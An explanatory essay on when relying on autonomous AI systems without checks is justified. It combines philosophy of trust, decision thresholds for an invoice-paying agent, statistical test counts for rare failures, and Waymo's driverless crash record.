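# When humans can reasonably rely on autonomous AI systems: the testing and reasoning designs required

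## What it means to rely on an AI system with good reason

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without a human approving each one. Examples include driverless cars and language-model agents that read documents, operate other programs and act on what they find. People hand work to such systems because checking every step would take nearly as much effort as doing the work themselves, but mistakes in unchecked steps go uncaught. Whoever uses such a system therefore has to decide when its conclusions are good enough to act on without checking. Philosophers have approached that decision by asking what justifies believing a machine's output, while engineers and statisticians have worked on measuring how often machines fail.

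A company might give an AI agent the job of paying its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent looks for the matching purchase order and delivery note, then either sends the money or passes the invoice to a clerk. The company relies on the agent when it lets a payment go out without anyone checking that particular payment. Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude. The finance director trusts the agent if she expects it to do its job and accepts the harm that follows if it doesn't. Trustworthiness is the agent's actual capacity to do that job.

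Reliance, trust and trustworthiness don't always occur together. A director with too few clerks may rely on an agent she doesn't trust, and people often trust what isn't trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified.

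### Trust to do a stated job

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines these relations exactly, starting with risk. A loan officer who uses AI credit scores can trust them only if she sees that a score could be wrong and that a wrong score would hurt her. If she already knows the answer and loses nothing when the AI gets it wrong, she isn't trusting it.

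Next they ask what the person trusts the system to do. They answer that trust in AI is always trust that the system will keep some "contract", meaning any stated piece of expected behaviour. "I trust this agent" is therefore incomplete until it names the behaviour, as in "I trust this agent to pay each valid invoice once, in full, to the account on file, and to pass everything else to a clerk". The contract should also include the conditions of use, since a medical classifier may do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with unusual features.

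One of their examples shows how much the wording of the job matters. A classifier sorts cases into two groups and gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. Suppose an explanation of its behaviour reveals that it is right far more often on some kinds of case than on others, a difference that a single overall score would not show. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but a user can now rely on it for the cases it handles well and ignore it on the rest.

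A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person's trust in the system is *warranted* if that capability causes the trust. This means the trust would change if the system became better or worse at its job, and if it wouldn't, the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay just as confident if someone swapped in a worse model behind it. Her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

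The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust the system, make it better or worse without telling them, and measure their trust again. This tests whether trust responds to performance, but not whether the level of trust is right. A director who always overestimates the agent's success rate by a few points would pass, because her estimate still falls when the agent gets worse. Reasonable reliance requires both warranted trust in this sense and a way to decide how well the system must perform.

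*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, defines a trustworthy system by two conditions. The system dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things when people employ it correctly, and the people it is meant to work with will dependably employ it correctly. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act after hours of boredom fails the second condition, however well the software drives. Tate separates trustworthiness from *assurance*, which requires the responsible authority to have enough justified confidence in the system to permit its use. He notes that early civil engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. Similarly, a company's invoice agent may be perfectly capable before anyone has grounds for saying so.

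### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI systems. On most accounts, trust between people requires reliance plus what Durán and Pozzi call the "extra factor", which is goodwill, a commitment or a moral duty, depending on the account. This factor explains why a friend who gives away a secret has betrayed you, while a car that won't start has only let you down.

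The best-known statement of the objection comes from Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guiding idea of those guidelines "conceptual nonsense", on the ground that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, lay out the argument behind the slogan:

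1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or heeds moral obligations, toward the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the question doesn't apply to them, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI' (2022)* warns that, in practice, people who keep using the phrase risk assigning responsibility to things that cannot bear it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, expects some developers to welcome this, since they could then blame the software's autonomy for harm that they caused.

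Zanotti and colleagues reply that the first premise does not hold for machines. They treat trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. Both arise where someone is vulnerable, and both require reliability and something more. In people this is goodwill or duty, while in AI systems it lies in choices that designers and users make, for instance about fairness, openness and human oversight. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. Such programs have matched or beaten human specialists in tests, yet some did significantly worse on dark skin, which could not be seen from a high overall accuracy.

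Other replies are weaker. According to Durán and Pozzi, Ferrario and colleagues hold that a physician trusts a medical system once she stops monitoring it. This avoids attributing motives to the machine, but Durán and Pozzi reasonably ask why reliance would ever require constant monitoring. The "simple trust" that Ferrario and colleagues describe looks very much like plain reliance.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "trustworthy". Metzinger's argument is strong against any suggestion that the invoice agent owes the company something or is to blame when it pays a fraudster. The people who built the agent and the people who switched it on remain answerable for that. The argument is weak against the claim that the agent can or cannot pay invoices correctly. That capacity is all that trustworthiness means in Jacovi and Miller's definition, and it is what the company needs to know about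 before it lets payments go out unchecked. A defender of trustworthy AI and a philosopher who would speak only of reliable AI could look at the same agent's records and agree on whether to check its payments.

### Understanding the system or knowing its record

The company could come to know that capacity in two ways, even though large AI systems are opaque. No person knows all the steps that matter to how their outputs came about. Jacovi and Miller give two reasons for believing a doctor. She may cite respectable studies for her diagnosis, or she may have a long history of correct diagnoses. People can have the same two kinds of reason for believing a machine.

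If people can see how a system reaches its results, they can see whether it reaches them for good reasons. Durán and Pozzi describe Quantitative Input Influence (their text has "Qualitative"), a method that measures how strongly each input affects an output. In one example, a model classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall in that class. The method attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his country of origin, as an observer might have suspected.

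Durán and Pozzi question why anyone should believe the analysis, an objection they call the transparency regress. The tool that explains the model is itself an algorithm, which may be biased, miss an important mechanism, or produce results skewed in favor of whoever commissioned it. Checking it with a second explanatory tool raises the same doubt about the second tool. Eventually people must either reach a tool simple enough to inspect directly, by which time the series of tools may have become useless in practice, or take one on faith.

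Explanations of an opaque system can be partly checked by testing what they predict. If an explanation attributes an output to marital status, changing the marital status should tend to change the output, and anyone can test whether it does. An explanatory tool whose predictions keep coming true deserves some belief, but because of its track record, so understanding an opaque system usually rests on a track record in the end. Knowing why a system gave an answer also does not establish that the answer is right. Durán and Pozzi mention a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Someone could trace exactly which facial features led to each verdict and still have no good reason to believe any of the verdicts.

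The view that a record can be enough goes by the name of computational reliabilism. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. It adapts an older idea in the theory of knowledge: a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Nobody has to open the black box. According to Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, people who use the theory in practice must still give reasons for calling a process reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four places to look for them:

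- verification and validation, meaning tests of whether the program computes what its designers intended and whether its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which examines whether results hold up when inputs or assumptions change;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

For the invoice agent, the history would be a file of past payments with a note of which ones were wrong.

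Rare but grave errors are the hardest case for this view. Durán and Pozzi imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose results generally agree with those of human oncologists, but which misdiagnoses one patient with cancer as healthy. Computational reliabilism accepts occasional errors and defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives scientifically valuable outputs more often than not, so the system still counts as reliable. The definition doesn't settle whether a physician should keep relying on it.

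Schmidt and Blatt attribute the problem to the theory's lack of a useful threshold for how often a process must be right. They argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes, and they use a well-known philosophical example. You drive past the bank on Friday, see a long queue and decide to deposit your cheque on Saturday, because you remember that the bank is open then. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, your memory is good enough. If it would mean disaster, you should go in and check the opening hours, even though your memory is equally reliable in both cases.

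They also object that the theory covers only the computer, even though a person forms the belief. A screen that reads "door, 100%" may fully convince a novice robot operator but leave an engineer cautious, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one and an unreliable process for the other. Most users can't assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers with access to the main design choices and known problems to do it for them.

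Records may still be the right kind of evidence, but the missed cancer shows that a success rate means little until someone specifies how much good a success does and how much harm a failure does.

### When unchecked reliance pays

Suppose that the system succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks. A right result brings a benefit B, a wrong one a loss L, and leaving the system unused brings zero. On average, each task done without a check is then worth

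p × B − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero exactly when

p > L / (B + L).

If benefit and loss are equal, the system has to be right more than half the time, which matches computational reliabilism's "more often than not." If the loss is a hundred times the benefit, it has to be right about 99% of the time. Schmidt and Blatt's claim that the standard should rise with the stakes follows from the formula.

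Most organisations have a further option, which is to use the system and check its work. Let a check cost *c* per task and catch a share *d* of the errors, and let a caught error be worth zero. Only the uncaught errors now do damage, so each task is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L − c.

Comparing this with zero shows when checked use beats no use:

p > ((1 − d) × L + c) / (B + (1 − d) × L).

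Dropping the check saves *c* and lets through the errors it would have caught, which cost (1 − p) × d × L on average. So unchecked use beats checked use when

1 − p < c / (d × L).

The invoice agent can be assessed with some invented figures. A correct payment saves the company $20 compared with a clerk handling the invoice by hand. A wrong one, sent twice or to a fraudster's account, loses $2,000. A clerk's check costs $5 and catches 80% of wrong payments, which are then handled by hand for no gain. Checked use is better than handling invoices by hand when *p*, the probability that a payment is correct, is above 405/420, or about 0.964. Unchecked use becomes the best choice when the failure rate is below 5/1,600, or *p* is above about 0.997.

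| Success rate p | Average value per invoice, unchecked | Average value per invoice, checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | −81.0 | −6.0 | Do not use the agent |
| 0.980 | −20.4 | 6.6 | Use it with checks |
| 0.995 | 9.9 | 12.9 | Use it with checks |
| 0.999 | 18.0 | 14.6 | Rely on it unchecked |

The company should keep the agent switched off if it makes more than about 36 wrong payments per thousand invoices, and should stop checking its work if it makes fewer than about three. The row for 0.995 is the most likely to mislead a manager. Unchecked use makes money there, as it does anywhere above 0.990, so a company that compared it only with having no agent would conclude that it could do without the clerk. It would then earn 3 less per invoice than if it had kept him.

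The thresholds depend heavily on how good the check is. If the clerk caught only half of the errors, checked use would be the best choice only at success rates between about 0.985 and 0.995. If he caught all of them, it would be the best choice even for an agent that was right barely more than a quarter of the time. If the catch rate were still 80% but each check cost more than about 16, checking would not be the best choice at any success rate. The formulas also assume that the clerk never stops a good payment and that he stays equally alert however rare errors become, which is optimistic given how people actually rely on machines.

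### What the rule leaves out

The calculation treats *p* as known, but the company has only some evidence about it, and working out how many tests would establish a rate like 0.997 is a separate problem. Suppose the finance director is 90% sure that the agent's success rate is 0.999 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 0.95. She should keep the checks, even though the more likely rate favours dropping them, because averaged over both possibilities, unchecked use is worth about $8 per invoice and checked use about $12.50. The average also understates the danger, because the same success rate applies to every invoice. If that rate is 0.95, 10,000 unchecked payments would lose the company around $810,000. Checks also reveal which rate is correct.

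Irreversible harm is harder to account for under this rule. The rule lets a hundred correct payments make up for one wrong one, which is reasonable if the company can absorb the loss but not if one bad payment would bankrupt it. Similarly, a patient whose cancer the system missed gains nothing from other people's correct diagnoses. One response is to raise L. If L were $2 million and everything else stayed the same, the agent would have to make fewer than about three errors per million payments before the company could stop checking. But for some losses no figure seems high enough, and as L grows without limit, the required success rate approaches 1, a rate that no amount of testing can demonstrate.

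Errors can also harm people who did not choose to rely on the agent. B and L in the example cover only the company. A small supplier whose payment goes astray may be unable to pay its own staff, and the calculation omits that harm unless someone decides to include it. Tate similarly points out that the stakeholders in self-driving cars include everyone else on the road, and that a regulator protecting public safety may tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer or a manufacturer. An average can also hide who gets hurt, as it did with the skin-cancer software. Suppose 5% of invoices come from foreign suppliers, and the agent handles 95% of those correctly and 99.95% of the rest. Its overall success rate is just over 0.997, high enough for unchecked reliance by the company's own figures, but its success rate on foreign suppliers' invoices is below the level at which the company should use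 the agent at all.

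## How many tests a claim of reliability needs

The finance director should drop the clerk's checks only if fewer than about 0.31% of the agent's payments are wrong. To find out, she can run the agent on invoices whose correct handling she already knows and count its mistakes. If it makes none, she can justify claiming a much lower error rate after testing 5,000 invoices than after testing 50.

### Counting clean tests

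Let *q* stand for the *failure probability*, the chance that the system fails on one task drawn from its intended use, so that q = 1 − p. If failing one task makes failing another neither more nor less likely, the system gets through *n* tasks without a failure with probability

(1 − q)^n.

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of completing 10 tasks without a failure, a 37% chance of completing 100, and just under a 5% chance of completing 299. So if an agent passes 299 tests without a failure, either its failure rate q is below 1% or it was lucky in a way that an agent that fails at least 1% of the time would be less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1% a *confidence bound* on q, at 95% confidence.

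For any other target, the company needs n large enough that (1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q,

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (invoice agent, use with checks) | 83 | 131 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.31% (invoice agent, use without checks) | 958 | 1,517 |
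| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours | about 4.7 billion hours |

One failure raises the count by more than half. The company now has to rule out the chance that a bad agent fails once or not at all, so it needs

(1 − q)^n + nq(1 − q)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05,

which works out at about 4.74/q. A second failure raises it to about 6.3/q, or some 2,010 invoices for the director's threshold.

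Good agents can also fail a test this strict. An agent that gets 99.9% of payments right has only a 38% chance of handling 958 invoices without a mistake. If the director decides beforehand to run 1,517 invoices and allow one mistake, that agent's chance of passing rises to about 55%, while a bad agent's chance stays at 5%. An agent may therefore fail only because the test was small.

Based on the first row of the table, the company can put the agent to work after 83 clean tests if the clerk checks each payment, and the checked payments then serve as further tests. Because the clerk notices only 80% of wrong payments, the company needs about 1,200 payments in which he finds nothing wrong, instead of 958. If the director looks at the tally every day and stops as soon as she likes the result, she needs a stricter rule than this one.

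The calculation is also valid only if the tests include each kind of invoice in the proportion in which it occurs in real use. Engineers call the mix of tasks and conditions in real use the *operational profile*, and tests often fail to match it.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest requirements

A computer can process a thousand invoices in an afternoon. But the standard most often quoted for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and by the same formula, testing for that would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Two papers published in 1993 worked out what this means for software.

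Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is a poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

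Engineers had hoped to save time by learning from the bugs they removed. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extends the curve to predict the rate after the next fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six recorded stages of debugging. On the fitted curve, the program would meet the flight standard once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because that bug would so rarely cause a failure.

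*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing has diminishing returns. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing one improves the program only slightly. In the test records of one command and control system, total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12, while estimated time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

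A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without trouble. A company that relies on a language-model agent has this problem whenever its supplier replaces the underlying model, because the old tests were, strictly speaking, tests of a different agent.

Littlewood and Strigini next consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for a further t hours is then

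t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds are even that it will last another 1,000. For even odds that it will last another billion hours, it must first run for a billion without failure. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs even odds on a million must more or less believe, before the test begins, that the system will last a million hours.

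Even a good development team with a good method provides only limited support for such a belief. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion of it should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12. The remaining one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target is far too high for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

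None of this rules out extremely reliable software. Their counterexample is the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year. People knew this because many copies had been running for a long time, and nobody could have known it on the day the first switch went into service.

Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to their flight standard takes only about 1.3 years. The invoice agent is closer to that case than to a flight computer, since it can work through a month's invoices overnight. The bottleneck in testing it, which Butler and Finelli mention next, is that somebody has to establish whether each answer was right.

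### Counting evidence from before the test

The figure of 958 does not account for anything the director knew beforehand, which may include the agent's record at another company or an analysis of its code. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence, but its ordinary form requires her to state how likely she thinks every possible failure probability between 0 and 1 is, and hardly anyone could do that honestly.

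*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only one or two limited statements from the assessor. Salako and Zhao give the details in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). The assessor might say, "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000." The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with the assessor's statements is least favourable to the system.

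In the simplest version the least favourable beliefs are easy to describe. Call the assessor's confidence θ, the ambitious target ε, and the level the system actually has to meet b. The 80% goes on a failure probability of exactly ε, because any better system would explain a clean record even more easily. The remaining 20% goes just above b. An agent that narrowly misses the requirement is the hardest kind to catch, whereas a terrible one soon gives itself away. After n clean tests, the director's confidence that the agent meets the requirement is at least

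θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With ε at 0.001 and b at the director's threshold of 0.0031, she needs 732 clean tests to reach 95% confidence. If she had started at 95%, she would need no tests. Starting at 90%, she would need 351. Starting at 60%, she would need 1,193, which is more than if she ignored prior evidence.

In that last case, fewer tests are needed because the conclusion relies more on the director's opinion, so the method is only as good as her reasons for that opinion. Salako and Zhao list evidence that could support it, including formal analysis of the code, the system's earlier performance, the history of similar systems and improvements in how developers build them. For a new AI agent, the history of similar systems is the doubtful item. Littlewood and Strigini observed that nobody had a convincing measure of how alike two programs are, and it is no easier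 to judge how alike two language models are. If the director says 90% because the demonstration impressed her, she runs about 600 fewer tests only by assuming what the tests were meant to establish.

### When the tests are not independent

The formulas so far treat each test as independent. Suppose the agent's mistakes depend entirely on the layout of the supplier's invoice, and the 958 test invoices come from 20 suppliers. The company has then effectively run about 20 tests, not 958, and 20 tests without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 14%.

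In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) measured how much dependence between tests can matter. They describe a system with two numbers, its failure probability x and the chance λ that it fails a test after failing the previous one. If tests are independent, λ equals x. At the other extreme, λ is 1 and the system either passes every test or fails every test, so its chance of passing all n tests is 1 − x, however large n is. A system with a failure probability slightly above 1 in 10,000 would then have almost a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests, and those tests would reveal no more than a single test would.

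They then considered a safety system for a nuclear power plant, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that successes and failures come in runs. As the number of tests without a failure grows, the confidence she can justify at first rises almost as fast as if she had no doubts about independence. Then it levels off, and with still more such tests it falls towards zero. By then, an assessor who assumed independence would be nearly certain that the system met its target.

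Good results can lower confidence, as the invoice agent shows. Suppose the director thinks that the best such an agent could do is one mistake per thousand invoices. An agent that good would process 10,000 invoices without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts. But if the scoring script were comparing the wrong columns and never reported a mistake, a perfect score would be certain. After a long enough clean run, a broken test therefore becomes the better explanation. Test cases that are much easier than real ones would have the same effect.

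Two further results fit this explanation. If the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, clean tests no longer undermine her confidence, because perfect software would also produce a perfect record. Her confidence levels off at about 93% if she began 70% sure that the software was perfect and saw a 5% chance that the test outcomes were correlated. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability*, Salako and Zhao also found that a record with some failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with none. A failure followed by successes proves that the test can register a failure and that the outcomes aren't perfectly correlated. Each additional failure still adds a lot to the testing required.

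These are worst-case results, which put the assessor's 5% of doubt wherever it does the most damage, and few real tests are perfectly correlated. The sensible response to a suspiciously long clean run is to keep testing and to check the test itself, for instance by inserting a payment known to be wrong and seeing whether the scorer flags it.

### Looking for failures where they cluster

If failures come in clusters, testers can also make use of that. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the number of tests needed to measure a rare failure rate rather than only bound it. If a language model gets one answer in 100,000 wrong, estimating that rate to within about a tenth of its value takes some ten million randomly drawn questions.

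The study used school-level arithmetic problems written as templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers. Each of nine templates produced about 100,000 versions, and three fairly small models answered them. The mistakes clustered around particular numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's mistakes came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Another model usually went wrong on a recipe problem when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water, because it converted cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

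They find such weak spots automatically with the *cross-entropy method*. It first draws versions of a problem evenly and notes which ones the model gets wrong. It then raises the odds of drawing the names and numbers that appeared in the wrong answers, draws again, and repeats this for ten rounds. By the end, it draws mostly from the weak spots.

A raw failure count from such a sample would greatly overstate the model's failure rate, so the method weights each failure by how often that version would come up in an even draw, divided by how often the method drew it. If the method draws the fraction 2/7 ten times as often as an even draw would, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. A fixed share of the draws, between 10% and 50%, still comes from the even mix, in case the search has missed weak spots.

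In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than sampling evenly to get an equally precise estimate. That result came from one model on one template, with each answer decided by a majority vote over 16 attempts. With four attempts, the method made almost no difference for the same model and template. In most of the results Kim and colleagues report, it reduced the number of questions by a factor of about one to ten, and they count each question as one unit of work, however many attempts the vote takes. The estimates were still precise enough to distinguish models that look alike on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b-low 0.025%.

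Despite the paper's title, most of the failure rates it measures are closer to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 than to "five nines" (one in 100,000). The method needs some failures to work from, so when a model made no mistakes, Kim and colleagues used the standard bound for error-free tests. The method also depends on tasks that a program can vary in known ways and mark automatically. Kim and colleagues expect it to do worse when failures are scattered, or when a user takes the model's first answer without a vote, as most people do.

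A company could try something similar on invoices by varying the currency, the supplier, the number of lines and whether the invoice is a duplicate. It might quickly learn that most of the agent's errors involve credit notes. But to estimate a failure probability from this, it would need to know what share of its real invoices are credit notes. The errors that worry it most, such as missing a new kind of fraud, may also depend on something it didn't think to vary.

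### What 271 million driverless miles support

Driverless car testing is the largest public attempt to establish an AI system's reliability by counting failures. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers. They used the American rate, which Salako and Zhao quote as 1.09 fatality events per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a fatality, about 275 million miles. Showing that their fatality rate was a tenth of the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles.

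In 2016, it seemed that nobody could complete such a demonstration before putting the cars on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has since come close to the smaller figure by carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. To calculate the human crash rate, its analysts divide the number of crashes reported to the police by the miles people drove there. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most.

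| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These differences are large enough to withstand considerable doubt about the method. For example, the benchmark for injury crashes is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The count of serious crashes is small, about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the human rate, and it may be incomplete because Waymo could not obtain every police report. But at 95% confidence, a count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of at most about 8, which is still far below 58.

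So the miles support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on average on ordinary streets in those five areas. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. As a partial answer, Waymo cites insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

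Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported three fatal collisions involving a Waymo as of August 2026. In two of them, a human driver rear-ended an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver reportedly struck a pedestrian, throwing the person's body against the side of a Waymo.

How close Waymo is to passing RAND's test depends on how these crashes are counted. If all three are counted against the 271 million miles, the rate is 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly the human figure, and the 95% upper bound is nearly 2.9. If all three are excluded because Waymo caused none of them, the miles fall just short of the 275 million required. Excluding them is too generous, since the human figure includes crashes in which a blameless driver was hit. That figure is also a poor match because it is a national rate, covering rural highways as well as city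 streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Critics raise other objections, which Quartz reported, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, when the total stood at 220 million miles. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and severe crashes are so rare that the counts remain small. Much of the evidence also comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners, so critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo has partly met this demand, since its crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But Waymo's researchers helped develop the benchmark, and an outside team might have made different choices.

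The first objection limits what the record can prove, because the comparison leaves out freeways and none of the five areas gets much snow. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could drive them into freeway construction zones at speed, after 13 such incidents in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere, as CBS News reported in *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. The excellent record on city streets did not reveal this problem because it included almost no freeway miles.

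The 271 million miles also cover more than one system. Waymo combines results from every software release since the service began, arguing that smaller groups would be too small for firm conclusions. This is a reasonable way to judge how the service as a whole has affected road safety, but it provides much weaker evidence about the latest release, or about the newer vehicles and four new cities, including Denver, that Waymo announced in July 2026. Before deploying each new release, Waymo relies on a separate internal review.

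Littlewood and Strigini's warning about fixes applies here too. In 2025, regulators documented Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software and finished installing a correction across its fleet that November. A year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo had reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so its crash statistics could keep improving while the fault persisted. Evidence that the cars now illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in a thousand encounters would take 2,995 such encounters without a violation, and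 miles driven without encountering a stopped school bus do not count.

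## Repeated runs and long tasks

Suppose the company tests two agents on a large set of invoices, and each handles 90% of them correctly. The first always fails on the same tenth of the invoices, say the credit notes, and gets the rest right. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice, so it may get an invoice right today and wrong tomorrow. The company would have to use the two agents in quite different ways, despite their identical average scores.

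### What the average leaves out

The difference appears when the director runs each agent on the same invoice five times. If she picks the invoice at random, the first agent gets all five attempts right with probability 0.90, and the second with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Testers call the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed *pass^k*. They also use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The first agent's *pass@5* is also 0.90, but the second's is 0.99999.

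If the company can recognise credit notes before the first agent acts, it can send them to the clerk and rely on the agent for everything else. The second agent has no such group of hard invoices to set aside. The company could instead have it decide each invoice three times before paying and follow the majority, which would be right 97.2% of the time if its errors on separate attempts were independent. That accuracy is enough to justify using the agent with checks, whereas 90% is not. A majority vote would not help the first agent because it makes the same mistake every time.

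*Outcome consistency* measures this difference. For each task, testers estimate *p*, the share of attempts that succeed, and calculate (2p − 1)^2. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is 1 for the first agent and 0.64 for the second.

Repeated runs are no substitute for new tasks, however. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average score. If testers draw M tasks at random and run each one N times, the variance of the average is

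(V + W/N) / M.

Here V is the variance of the success probability from task to task, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which reflects how much the outcome varies between attempts at the same task. For the first invoice agent V is 0.09 and W is zero, and for the second V is zero and W is 0.09. One run on each of 100 invoices therefore gives a standard error of 3 percentage points for both agents. Running each invoice five times reduces the error to 1.3 points for the second agent but doesn't change it for the first, because the first agent gets the same result every time it attempts a given invoice.

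Testers who count repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks will claim too much precision. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each and found a standard error of 7.3 points. Counting the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

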